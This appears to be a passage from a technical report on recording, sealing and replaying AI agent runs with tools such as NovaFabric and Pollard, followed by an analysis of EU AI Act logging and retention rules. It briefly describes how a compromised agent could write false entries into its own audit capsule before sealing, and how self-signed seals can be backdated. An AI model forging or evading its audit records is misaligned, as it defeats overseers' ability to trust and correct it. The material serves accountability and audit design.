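Zhu and Chang tested ClaimReceipt only on the hotel market and mainly on one family of models. The experiment with 30 attempts used one 3-billion-parameter model and one repeat per assignment. A coding agent or a refund agent would need a different list of claims and required fields. Nobody outside the team has built a second verifier from the specification, so it is unclear whether two verifiers would produce the same result from the same evidence.

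An unplanned follow-up suggests that they might not. The researchers had planned to give a language model the specification and ask it to predict the verifier's results for 11 cases in a single response. The model reached its output limit before giving a final answer, so there was nothing to score. They then asked about each case separately. Ten of the 11 answers were readable, and only three matched the verifier.

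The most common mistake concerned timing. The expected result depends on whether a fault happened before or after someone committed the evidence, but the specification does not give each fault's timing. A person might have inferred it, and the test involved only one model, so the low score could partly reflect that model's reading ability. The researchers drafted a correction but did not adopt it, because a new test on the same 11 cases would have measured a specification written to fit those cases.

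## Sealing a whole run so that it can be replayed

ClaimReceipt keeps the evidence for a fixed list of claims. The refund shop can't write that list in advance, because it doesn't know which refund a customer will dispute, or why. It can instead record each whole run and seal the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili built NovaFabric, the open-source recorder mentioned earlier, for this purpose. His October 2026 technical report describes version 0.107.0. According to the project page for version 0.109.0, from 22 November, the software is still in beta and its file formats may change before version 1.0.

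### What a Run Capsule contains

A Run Capsule is a directory of ordinary files that records one command. NovaFabric also keeps searchable databases, but it can rebuild those from the capsules, so the capsules are the authoritative record. To record the refund agent, the shop puts `nova capture` in front of the command that starts it. NovaFabric then loads hooks into the agent's Python process to record calls made through the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries, the Model Context Protocol and several common web clients.

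| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `capsule.yaml` | Run identifier, status, times, and digests of the evidence files |
| `model-calls.jsonl` | Each request to the model and its response |
| `tool-calls.jsonl` | Each tool call |
| `trace.jsonl` | Spans, as in an ordinary trace |
| `assets.jsonl` | Registered assets the run used |
| `lineage.jsonl` | Links between the run and what it read or produced |
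| `env.lock` | The software environment |
| `replay.yaml` | Rules for replaying the run |
| `redaction-proof.json` | What the secret scan checked and removed |
| `outputs/` | The program's printed output and errors |
| `.seal/` | The seal, if the shop has set up sealing |

The details that belong in a run manifest are spread over several of these files. For example, the environment is in `env.lock` and the model's settings are in `model-calls.jsonl`. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that capture currently leaves the `inputs/` folder empty. If the agent read a customer's photograph from disk, the shop would therefore have to keep its own copy.

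When the agent's process ends, NovaFabric scans the files for secrets, removes any it finds, and then computes the digests from the redacted text. The scan looks for known formats of keys and tokens, not passwords or personal data in general. NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every capture level, even the one called "minimal", so a capsule needs as much protection as the customer's conversation.

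An experimental option encrypts one person's data during capture. Deleting the key later makes that data unreadable without changing any bytes the digests cover. This avoids the conflict between erasure and hash chains that arises in the Agent Transfer Protocol, but only for runs the shop captured with the option on.

The shop can export one or more capsules for an auditor as an Evidence Bundle, a ZIP file with signed statements about its contents. Since version 0.107, the signatures cover every file in the bundle, including the instructions for verifying it. The auditor can check the signatures with standard tools, without NovaFabric. The bundle contains its own public key, but the auditor must obtain the expected key independently, as with Sahu's receipts.

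### Linking capsules to each other and to artifacts

A run whose sub-agents work on other machines can produce several capsules. Each capsule has its own `run_id`, a child capsule also has a `parent_run_id`, and all of them share a `global_run_id`. The `global_run_id` is the closest to a run identifier in the sense used here, because it covers the sub-agents too.

In NovaFabric's design, a parent capsule is complete once all its expected children have arrived. If only some arrive, the default status is "partially complete", though an operator can treat this as a failure. If the parent is still missing after 24 hours, a placeholder keeps its children together.

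The "complete" status can apply even when a child has failed, because a failed child still counts as having arrived. If the parent never declared how many children to expect, one arrival is enough. The expected count, like an experiment manifest, is useful only if someone fixes it beforehand. This part of the design also exists only as library code that `nova capture` never calls. A reviewer can display the tree of capsules and see that a parent is missing, but can't tell from the tree that a child is missing if it never wrote a capsule.

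Lineage links connect runs to artifacts. In the refund example, one link could record that run-41 consumed a certain version of the prompt, and another that it produced the confirmation letter. If the shop later finds a mistake in the prompt, it can search for everything downstream of that version. Importing a capsule again replaces the run's existing links in the graph instead of duplicating them.

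The format also has separate links for writing to and reading from an agent's memory. If one run stored the false statement that refunds never need approval, a reviewer could distinguish that run from the later runs that relied on the statement.

### The five replay modes

NovaFabric uses "replay" broadly. Only two of its five modes run the agent's program again:

| Mode | Runs the program? | What it does |
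|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Displays the record |
| Semantic | No | Scores the similarity of recorded responses by their text, not their meaning |
| Exact | No | Reports whether the run is eligible for a byte-exact rerun |
| Mocked | Yes | Supplies recorded model responses and tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | Does the same after changing one recorded event |

The name "exact" is misleading, because this mode only checks that the environment is fixed and that every model call has a seed. Since version 0.106, NovaFabric has refused to sign a statement of exact replay for a run that doesn't qualify.

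In mocked replay, the agent's program starts again from the beginning. Whenever it calls the model, software inside the process returns the stored response instead of contacting the provider. If the original call ended in an error, the program receives that error again. Results from Model Context Protocol tools also come from the capsule. An experimental feature does the same for other Python tools that the developer has declared, but only if the capsule contains their full results, not just digests.

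A declared tool without a stored result may have to run for real. NovaFabric classifies these tools by their effects and requires a separate permission for each level of effect, so a tool that only reads data needs a different option from one that makes payments. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them. If the agent's own code could contact the payment service directly, the shop should replay the run without working payment credentials.

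By default, any of these divergences makes the replay fail:

- The program makes a model call that has no recorded response.
- The program makes a tool call that matches nothing in the record.
- The program finishes without using all the recorded responses.

Suppose a developer fixes the duplicate $180 payment by ending the run once the confirmation letter has gone out. A mocked replay then fails, even though the fix works, because it never uses the stored model response that proposed att-4. To test the fix, the developer can capture a new run and compare its capsule with the original using `nova diff`.

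A replay's exit code gives a first indication of what happened:

| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The replay succeeded |
| 1 | The replay diverged or failed in another way |
| 2 | The environment didn't match or a necessary file was unusable, so nothing ran |
| 3 | NovaFabric couldn't enforce a rule for replacing a tool, so it didn't start |
| 124 | The program hadn't finished after 600 seconds |

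If the replayed program itself exits with an error, NovaFabric returns the program's code instead, so a reviewer should also read the result file.

Even a successful mocked replay may not recompute the refund denial. If the enforcement point is behind a Model Context Protocol server, the program receives the recorded denial of att-1, and nothing evaluates version 7 of the policy. A PACE replay repeats the enforcement point's decisions, but it starts from stored proposals and doesn't test the program that led to them. A reviewer who wants to check both the program and the policy decisions needs both kinds of replay.

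### Why capture continues when replay would stop

NovaFabric records the agent while customers are using it. If the disk is full and the recorder can't save a call, stopping the agent would deny someone a refund because of a logging fault. NovaFabric therefore fails open by default, meaning it logs the error and lets the call continue.

By default, a replay stops when the program departs from the record, which is acceptable because no customer is waiting for it. After that point, the remaining recorded responses may not match the program's requests, and a replay that continued could finish normally with a meaningless result. The `--permissive` option continues the replay anyway and records each divergence. With this option, model calls of a kind that NovaFabric can't imitate go to the real provider, so the result can mix old and new output.

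Failing open means that a capsule can have gaps. NovaFabric writes the number of records it dropped to `capture-health.json`. The digests in a sealed capsule cover this file, so nobody can delete the count later without detection. A reviewer should read the file before concluding that a call missing from the capsule never happened.

The file lists only the failures that the recorder noticed. A call through a client without a hook can be missing from the record while the count of dropped records stays at zero. Agents written in other languages need one of NovaFabric's proxies, which sit between the agent and the services it calls. The existing "strict" capture mode prevents overlapping captures from starting but doesn't guarantee a complete record. An option to abort a run that NovaFabric can't seal is only planned.

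Mocked replay can reveal some of these gaps. If the recorder lost the response in which the model proposed att-2, the replay will stop when the program requests that response. The reviewer then knows that the program and the record do not match, but not which one is wrong.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026), a Python library that developers wrap around an agent's model and tool calls, takes the opposite approach. It must reserve resources for each call before the call runs, and it refuses new calls if the shared database is unavailable. An outage would therefore stop refunds instead of leaving them unrecorded. But if the payment service pays a refund just before the database fails, Pollard can't determine whether repeating the payment is safe.

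Pollard also misses any call that the developer didn't wrap. In tests with an independent count of 360 events, wrapping everything captured all 360. Wrapping only the model calls missed all 120 tool events, and wrapping only the tools missed all 240 model events.

### When a capsule is intact but not trusted

Sealing is optional in NovaFabric. Without a seal, the digests in `capsule.yaml` give little protection, because anyone who edits a file can also update its digest. A seal includes a signature and a log entry, and the shop can add a timestamp:

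| Part of the seal | What it can prove | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed the capsule | A reliable link between the key and a person or company |
| Timestamp | The signed record existed by a certain time | A timestamp authority that the reviewer trusts |
| Log entry | The seal has a certain place in the log | A copy of the log that the sealer can't rewrite |

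Suppose the vendor that runs the shop's agent creates its own signing key, timestamp certificate and log. It could write a capsule today, backdate it to last month and seal it. The files would match their digests and the signature would verify, so the capsule would be intact. But the reviewer would have only the vendor's word for who signed it and when.

NovaFabric reports these weaknesses separately from the integrity checks. It labels the signer "self-asserted" and the timestamp "unanchored", meaning that the reviewer supplied no trusted authority to check it against. A log proof stored in the capsule shows only that the log data is consistent with itself, since no outside witness has signed the state of the log. The `nova verify` command can still succeed despite these weaknesses unless the reviewer adds `--strict`.

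Even with trusted keys and authorities, the records can be false. The hooks run inside the agent's process, which can write to the capsule's directory before NovaFabric seals it. A compromised agent could therefore add a false entry, which the seal would then protect.

A reviewer also needs the number of entries, as an older version of NovaFabric's log shows. In logs created before version 0.106, the Merkle tree duplicated the last item of any level that had an odd number of items, so the lists `[a, b, c]` and `[a, b, c, c]` had the same root. NovaFabric now stores the number of entries with the root, and newer logs use a construction that gives the two lists different roots.

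Checking the whole log requires recomputing its root from every entry. For a million entries, this took about 1.4 seconds, and the complete check took 1.9 seconds on a test server. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier target of under 200 milliseconds because no release had met it.

### Overhead and the missing evaluation

Published figures for the cost of capturing a run range from a fraction of a second to several seconds, depending on what the test included:

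| Measurement | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of an empty program | Median of 168.8 ms | 30 runs, with hooks loaded only when needed |
| Full capture, fixed cost per run | Mean of 4.56 s | Azure D8s_v5 virtual machine |
| Full capture, added cost per call | 0.41–0.55 ms | Same series of cloud tests |

The fixed overhead stayed about the same as the workload grew by a factor of 62. At these rates, an agent would have to make more than 8,000 calls before the combined per-call overhead exceeded the fixed overhead. The refund run makes only a few calls, so nearly all of its overhead would come from starting and finishing the capture.

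Some of this overhead comes from loading every supported library at the start, whether or not the agent uses it. The OpenAI library alone took about 717 milliseconds to load. When NovaFabric loaded libraries only as needed, the time for a program that made no model calls fell from 2,068 to 464 milliseconds. Still, no measurement met the project's target of 50 milliseconds for capturing an empty program.

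The cloud measurements date from 28 August 2026, and the project can no longer get equivalent machines. It plans to repeat the tests on other hardware by 1 March 2027 or relabel the figures as targets. A team considering NovaFabric should measure the overhead on its own agent.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili evaluated an earlier release of NovaFabric in a separate paper. In that release, mocked replay did not yet supply recorded results from Model Context Protocol tools or declared Python tools, the seal did not protect file names, and a timestamp's signature did not have to pass verification. The earlier results are therefore not evidence that tool replay works. The October report contains no new experiments, and the author lists a new evaluation, especially of tool replay, as future work.

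### Hosted models as an obstacle to replay

A capsule can preserve everything a hosted model returned, but a reviewer can't make the provider's model return it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives two reasons why responses vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers also process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware does the calculation. If two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the response may then differ.

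Shah's software, also called Causal Agent Replay, therefore reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones but doesn't guarantee an identical run. The paper gives no match rates for particular models. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time, which agrees with Khatchadourian's tests of local models.

*Pollard* takes a stricter approach by separating the replay of stored results from new runs. Each step has an identifier computed from four values:

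`identifier = H(label, parent, kind, attempt, input)`

H is a hash function and the label is a fixed prefix. The other inputs are the identifier of the previous step, the kind of step, the attempt number and the step's input. Because the previous step is included, a refund request made after an approval has a different identifier from the same request made before it. Acta's `action_ref` does not include the previous step. In Syed and Silaghi's tests, a simpler cache that matched calls only by their arguments mixed up results from different points in a run 930 times.

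During a strict replay, Pollard returns a stored result only if the identifier and the result's digest both match. Otherwise the replay fails without making the call. Tests with a function designed to reveal any outside call found none in 155 observations.

Syed and Silaghi, like Seyedkazemi Ardebili, treat a new run on a hosted model as a new experiment. Their run manifests contain software versions, model identifiers, request settings, limits and the reason each trial ended. They keep the manifests private but publish digests of the sets of files, so an auditor who later receives the files can check them against the digests.

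The researchers' own hosted tests had problems with both the models and the records. In two trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable to generate a response, although the provider had just accepted a token-counting request for it. In another case, a process kept running after someone interrupted its terminal window, so the signed plan for the next set of trials understated the first set's spending. The researchers stopped the second set and corrected the accounts.

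A provider can also replace a model without changing its public name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool for experiments on agents that records both the model a researcher requested and the model the provider reports using. If the reported name changes halfway through a study, the researcher can analyze the two groups of runs separately. Because the provider may change the model without changing the reported name, TRACE can also run trials in random order, which reduces the risk that such a change will look like an effect of the experiment.

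TRACE also saves the complete text sent to the model before each call. Hagar's own experiment shows why this matters. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, with the same search results available under every condition. Adding one sentence to the agent's memory saying that the user liked a certain publisher made the agent 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources. A run manifest that listed the model, prompt and tools but omitted the memory would not explain the difference.

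Generating new model output during a replay is more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for checking a record. To investigate the duplicate refund, Causal Agent Replay would return to the state before each step and let the model decide again many times. It would then compare how often the duplicate payment occurred. Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so even a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new decision still changes the outcome.

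This method found the right step in a constructed test with three steps and a known cause. Shah used simulated tools and excluded tools with real side effects, because repeating a refund run hundreds of times could otherwise issue hundreds of payments. The method also assumes that the model is the one that made the original decisions. If the provider has replaced it, the new runs may expose a weakness in the current model that had nothing to do with the original refund.

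## What the EU AI Act requires logs to show

NovaFabric's developer chose what a capsule contains, and the shop can choose how long to keep one. The law limits these choices for some AI systems in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which are either AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III or AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

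A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both groups, but an agent that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would not. If the bank rents the agent from a vendor, then under the Act the vendor is the provider because it put the system on the market, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system.

### Which events a log must cover

Article 12 says that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these records:

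- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The article doesn't list the events that serve these purposes. The provider has to work them out from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains.

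The Act sets a fixed minimum for log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces from a street camera with a watch list. The system must be able to log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data for any search that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A reviewer could use these records to investigate a false match, but not to find a person whom the system failed to recognize. The minimum also doesn't expressly include the database's version. If the police add faces every day, the database's name alone won't show whose faces it contained during a given search.

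### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and Cyberday's *Minimum log retention periods in deployed high-risk AI systems* reproduce nearly identical wording.

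Both retention duties apply only to logs that the party itself controls. If the lending agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have the detailed log while the bank has only the agent's recommendation. A credit bureau that answered the agent's query has its own record, which neither the vendor nor the bank controls. That independent record could reveal a call missing from the vendor's log, but neither duty covers it.

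Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. They can also meet the Act's duty to monitor the system by following the financial rules on internal governance, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

### Application dates after the July 2026 amendment

The logging and retention duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates as of December 2026 are:

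| Provision | Annex III uses, including lending | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26: logging, retention and deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, under Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own start date still apply from August 2026. Formally, the right to an explanation therefore already applies.

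It is unclear whether a loan applicant can rely on Article 86's right to an explanation now. The article covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly, and it makes no exception for Article 86. A bank could use either point to refuse an explanation, while the applicant could answer that lawmakers postponed three sections but not Article 86. The applicant may also have another route, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains an equivalent right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that this may limit the practical effect of Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide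 the right.

The exemption gives providers a reason to keep run manifests. A vendor that regularly replaces its agent's model or tools may have to show that the design has not changed significantly, which is hard without a record of each version.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank puts a new lending agent into service in January 2028, when all these rules apply to it. In March, the agent fetches an applicant's credit report, reads her monthly income from a payslip and calls a scoring tool. The bank's policy requires an income of at least €2,500, but the agent records €2,400 and recommends a refusal. An employee accepts the recommendation, and the applicant asks why she was refused.

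The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, so a person affected by a bank's AI-assisted decision should already know that AI was involved. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives them the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank, not the vendor, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

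The bank could tell the applicant that the agent gathered the data and recommended a refusal, that an employee made the decision, and that her income was below the minimum. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If the applicant earns €2,900 and the agent misread her payslip, she can discover the error only if the bank also tells her which income figure the agent used.

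Explaining a decision to the person affected is not among the three purposes in Article 12, and Article 86 does not mention logs. A bank could therefore have logs that satisfy Article 12 but are not enough for a good explanation:

| Record of the loan decision | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Automatic log of events | Required |
| Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Required, but the provider works out which ones |
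| Each tool call | Not specified |
| Identifier that links the calls to the application | Not specified |
| Exact version of the lending policy | Not specified |
| Exact version of the model | Not specified, though logs must help identify substantial modifications |
| Employee who accepted the recommendation | Specified only for remote biometric identification |
| Signature or hash chain | Not specified |
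| Credit bureau's own record of the query | Not specified |

A record that the Act does not specify may still be necessary in practice. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably decide that a lending agent's log fails this test if nobody can match its tool calls to individual applications. Guda and colleagues described this fault in their lending deployment. The log may also need to record exact policy versions, because a bank cannot reliably explain a refusal if it can no longer identify the rule it applied. The case for requiring signatures and records from a second party is weaker, because an honest bank can trace a decision without them.

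The appliedAI Institute recommends unique run identifiers for reconstructing how a model was generated. These runs are part of building the model, so their identifiers would not link the agent's calls to the loan application.

The bank could get better evidence from its suppliers through contracts. The amended Article 25 requires a provider and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts free and open-source tools offered to the public, except general-purpose AI models. The vendor could use such an agreement to have the credit bureau return an attempt identifier with every report, or sign the report, although the Act requires neither.

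The amended Article 77 also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system, for example when they suspect discrimination in lending. They must receive it in accessible language and a machine-readable format. This makes the files easier to search, but separate machine-readable logs may still share no identifier.

Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, while the six-month minimum for keeping the log of a March decision ends in September. An applicant who asks in October may find that the bank has deleted the log, so the bank should base its retention period on how long applicants have to complain.

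### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on AI system logging, could settle some of the details that the Act leaves open. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. An information model defines what kinds of information a log contains and how they relate. It would be a natural place to define run and attempt identifiers, but the published summary mentions neither.

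StandICT.eu lists the standard as a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, already lists the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but the European version as a final draft. Neither gives a publication date for the international standard. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives a date of 14 June 2027 for the European version, less than six months before the logging duties begin for lending.

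Even after the standard is published, providers that follow it would get the AI Act's presumption of conformity for harmonized standards only once the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template. Because the logs are meant partly to support this monitoring, the guidance could help providers decide which events to record.

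The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that describe which technologies a certification body is qualified to assess, but this entry adds no logging duty for agents.

### The Agent Audit Trail's claim to address the Act

Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail as a format that addresses the Act's requirements and includes a compliance checklist. The checklist is the author's own mapping in an individual Internet-Draft, not a finding by a regulator or an assessment body. Several entries do not match the law:

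| Sharif's draft | The Act |
|---|---|
| The logging duty takes effect in August 2026 | It takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognized standards | Article 12(2) gives the purposes of the logs |
| Article 12 sets the retention period | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(1) contains the list with times of use and a reference database | Article 12(3) contains it, for remote biometric identification only |
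| Article 12(4) covers credit institutions | Article 12 has only three paragraphs |

The revision with these entries is dated 19 August 2026, almost four weeks after the amendment appeared. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a life cycle standard for AI systems rather than a logging standard.

Some of the proposed fields would not supply the required information either. For the reference database, the checklist gives the agent's identifier and version and the model's identifier, none of which identifies a database. For the input data that led to a match, it gives a digest, but Article 12 refers to the data itself.

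The format could still help the bank. Decision records have optional fields for the model and the policy. For high-risk systems, the draft also requires a record before any action that changes an outside system, which goes further than Article 12. However, the outcome `denied` means a policy check blocked the agent's action. A refused loan would more naturally be a completed decision of type `reject` with the outcome `success`, so a search for `denied` could miss every refused applicant.

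### Keeping logs while limiting personal data

The GDPR requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's amended Article 2 leaves the GDPR in force, and its articles on retention allow data protection law to change the six-month minimum. The GDPR's right to erasure also has an exception for data that an organization must process under a legal obligation. The bank can therefore usually justify keeping the logs that the Act requires, but it will find it harder to justify logging extra details just in case or keeping logs for years.

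Sharif's solution is to store digests in the audit records instead of raw inputs and outputs. Someone who steals the log learns less about the applicant, and the bank can delete her payslip without breaking a hash chain. If she later supplies the same file, a reviewer can confirm it is the one the agent read. A new scan of the payslip would not match, because its bytes would differ.

How much a reviewer can do depends on what the bank keeps beside the digests:

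| What the bank keeps | What a reviewer can do | What a reviewer cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, values and policy | Check how the agent read the payslip and rerun the policy | Prove that the bank logged every call |
| Values, policy and document digests | Explain the refusal and repeat the income comparison | Check the payslip, unless the applicant supplies the original file |
| Digests only | Check whether a supplied file matches | Explain the refusal |

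Digests can also reveal personal data. Someone could work out a monthly income from its digest by hashing every plausible amount, as with the refund. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original content, which is realistic only for something longer, such as a whole payslip. The draft tells organizations to look for personal data "even in hashed form". Yet it also claims that replacing a record with a tombstone removes all personal data, even though it recommends that the tombstone keep a digest of the erased content.

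Sharif also argues that the Act requires operational logs but not personal data. This is wrong for remote biometric identification, where the required records include matched input data and the identities of the people who verified the result. The argument also helps the bank little, because the main elements of a loan decision are facts about the applicant.

For lending, the middle option in the table is a reasonable default. The bank could keep the compared values and the policy for as long as an applicant can complain, and store the payslip separately with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. Once an applicant disputes a decision, the bank should suspend deletion of the payslip, because it may be the only evidence that the agent misread her income.
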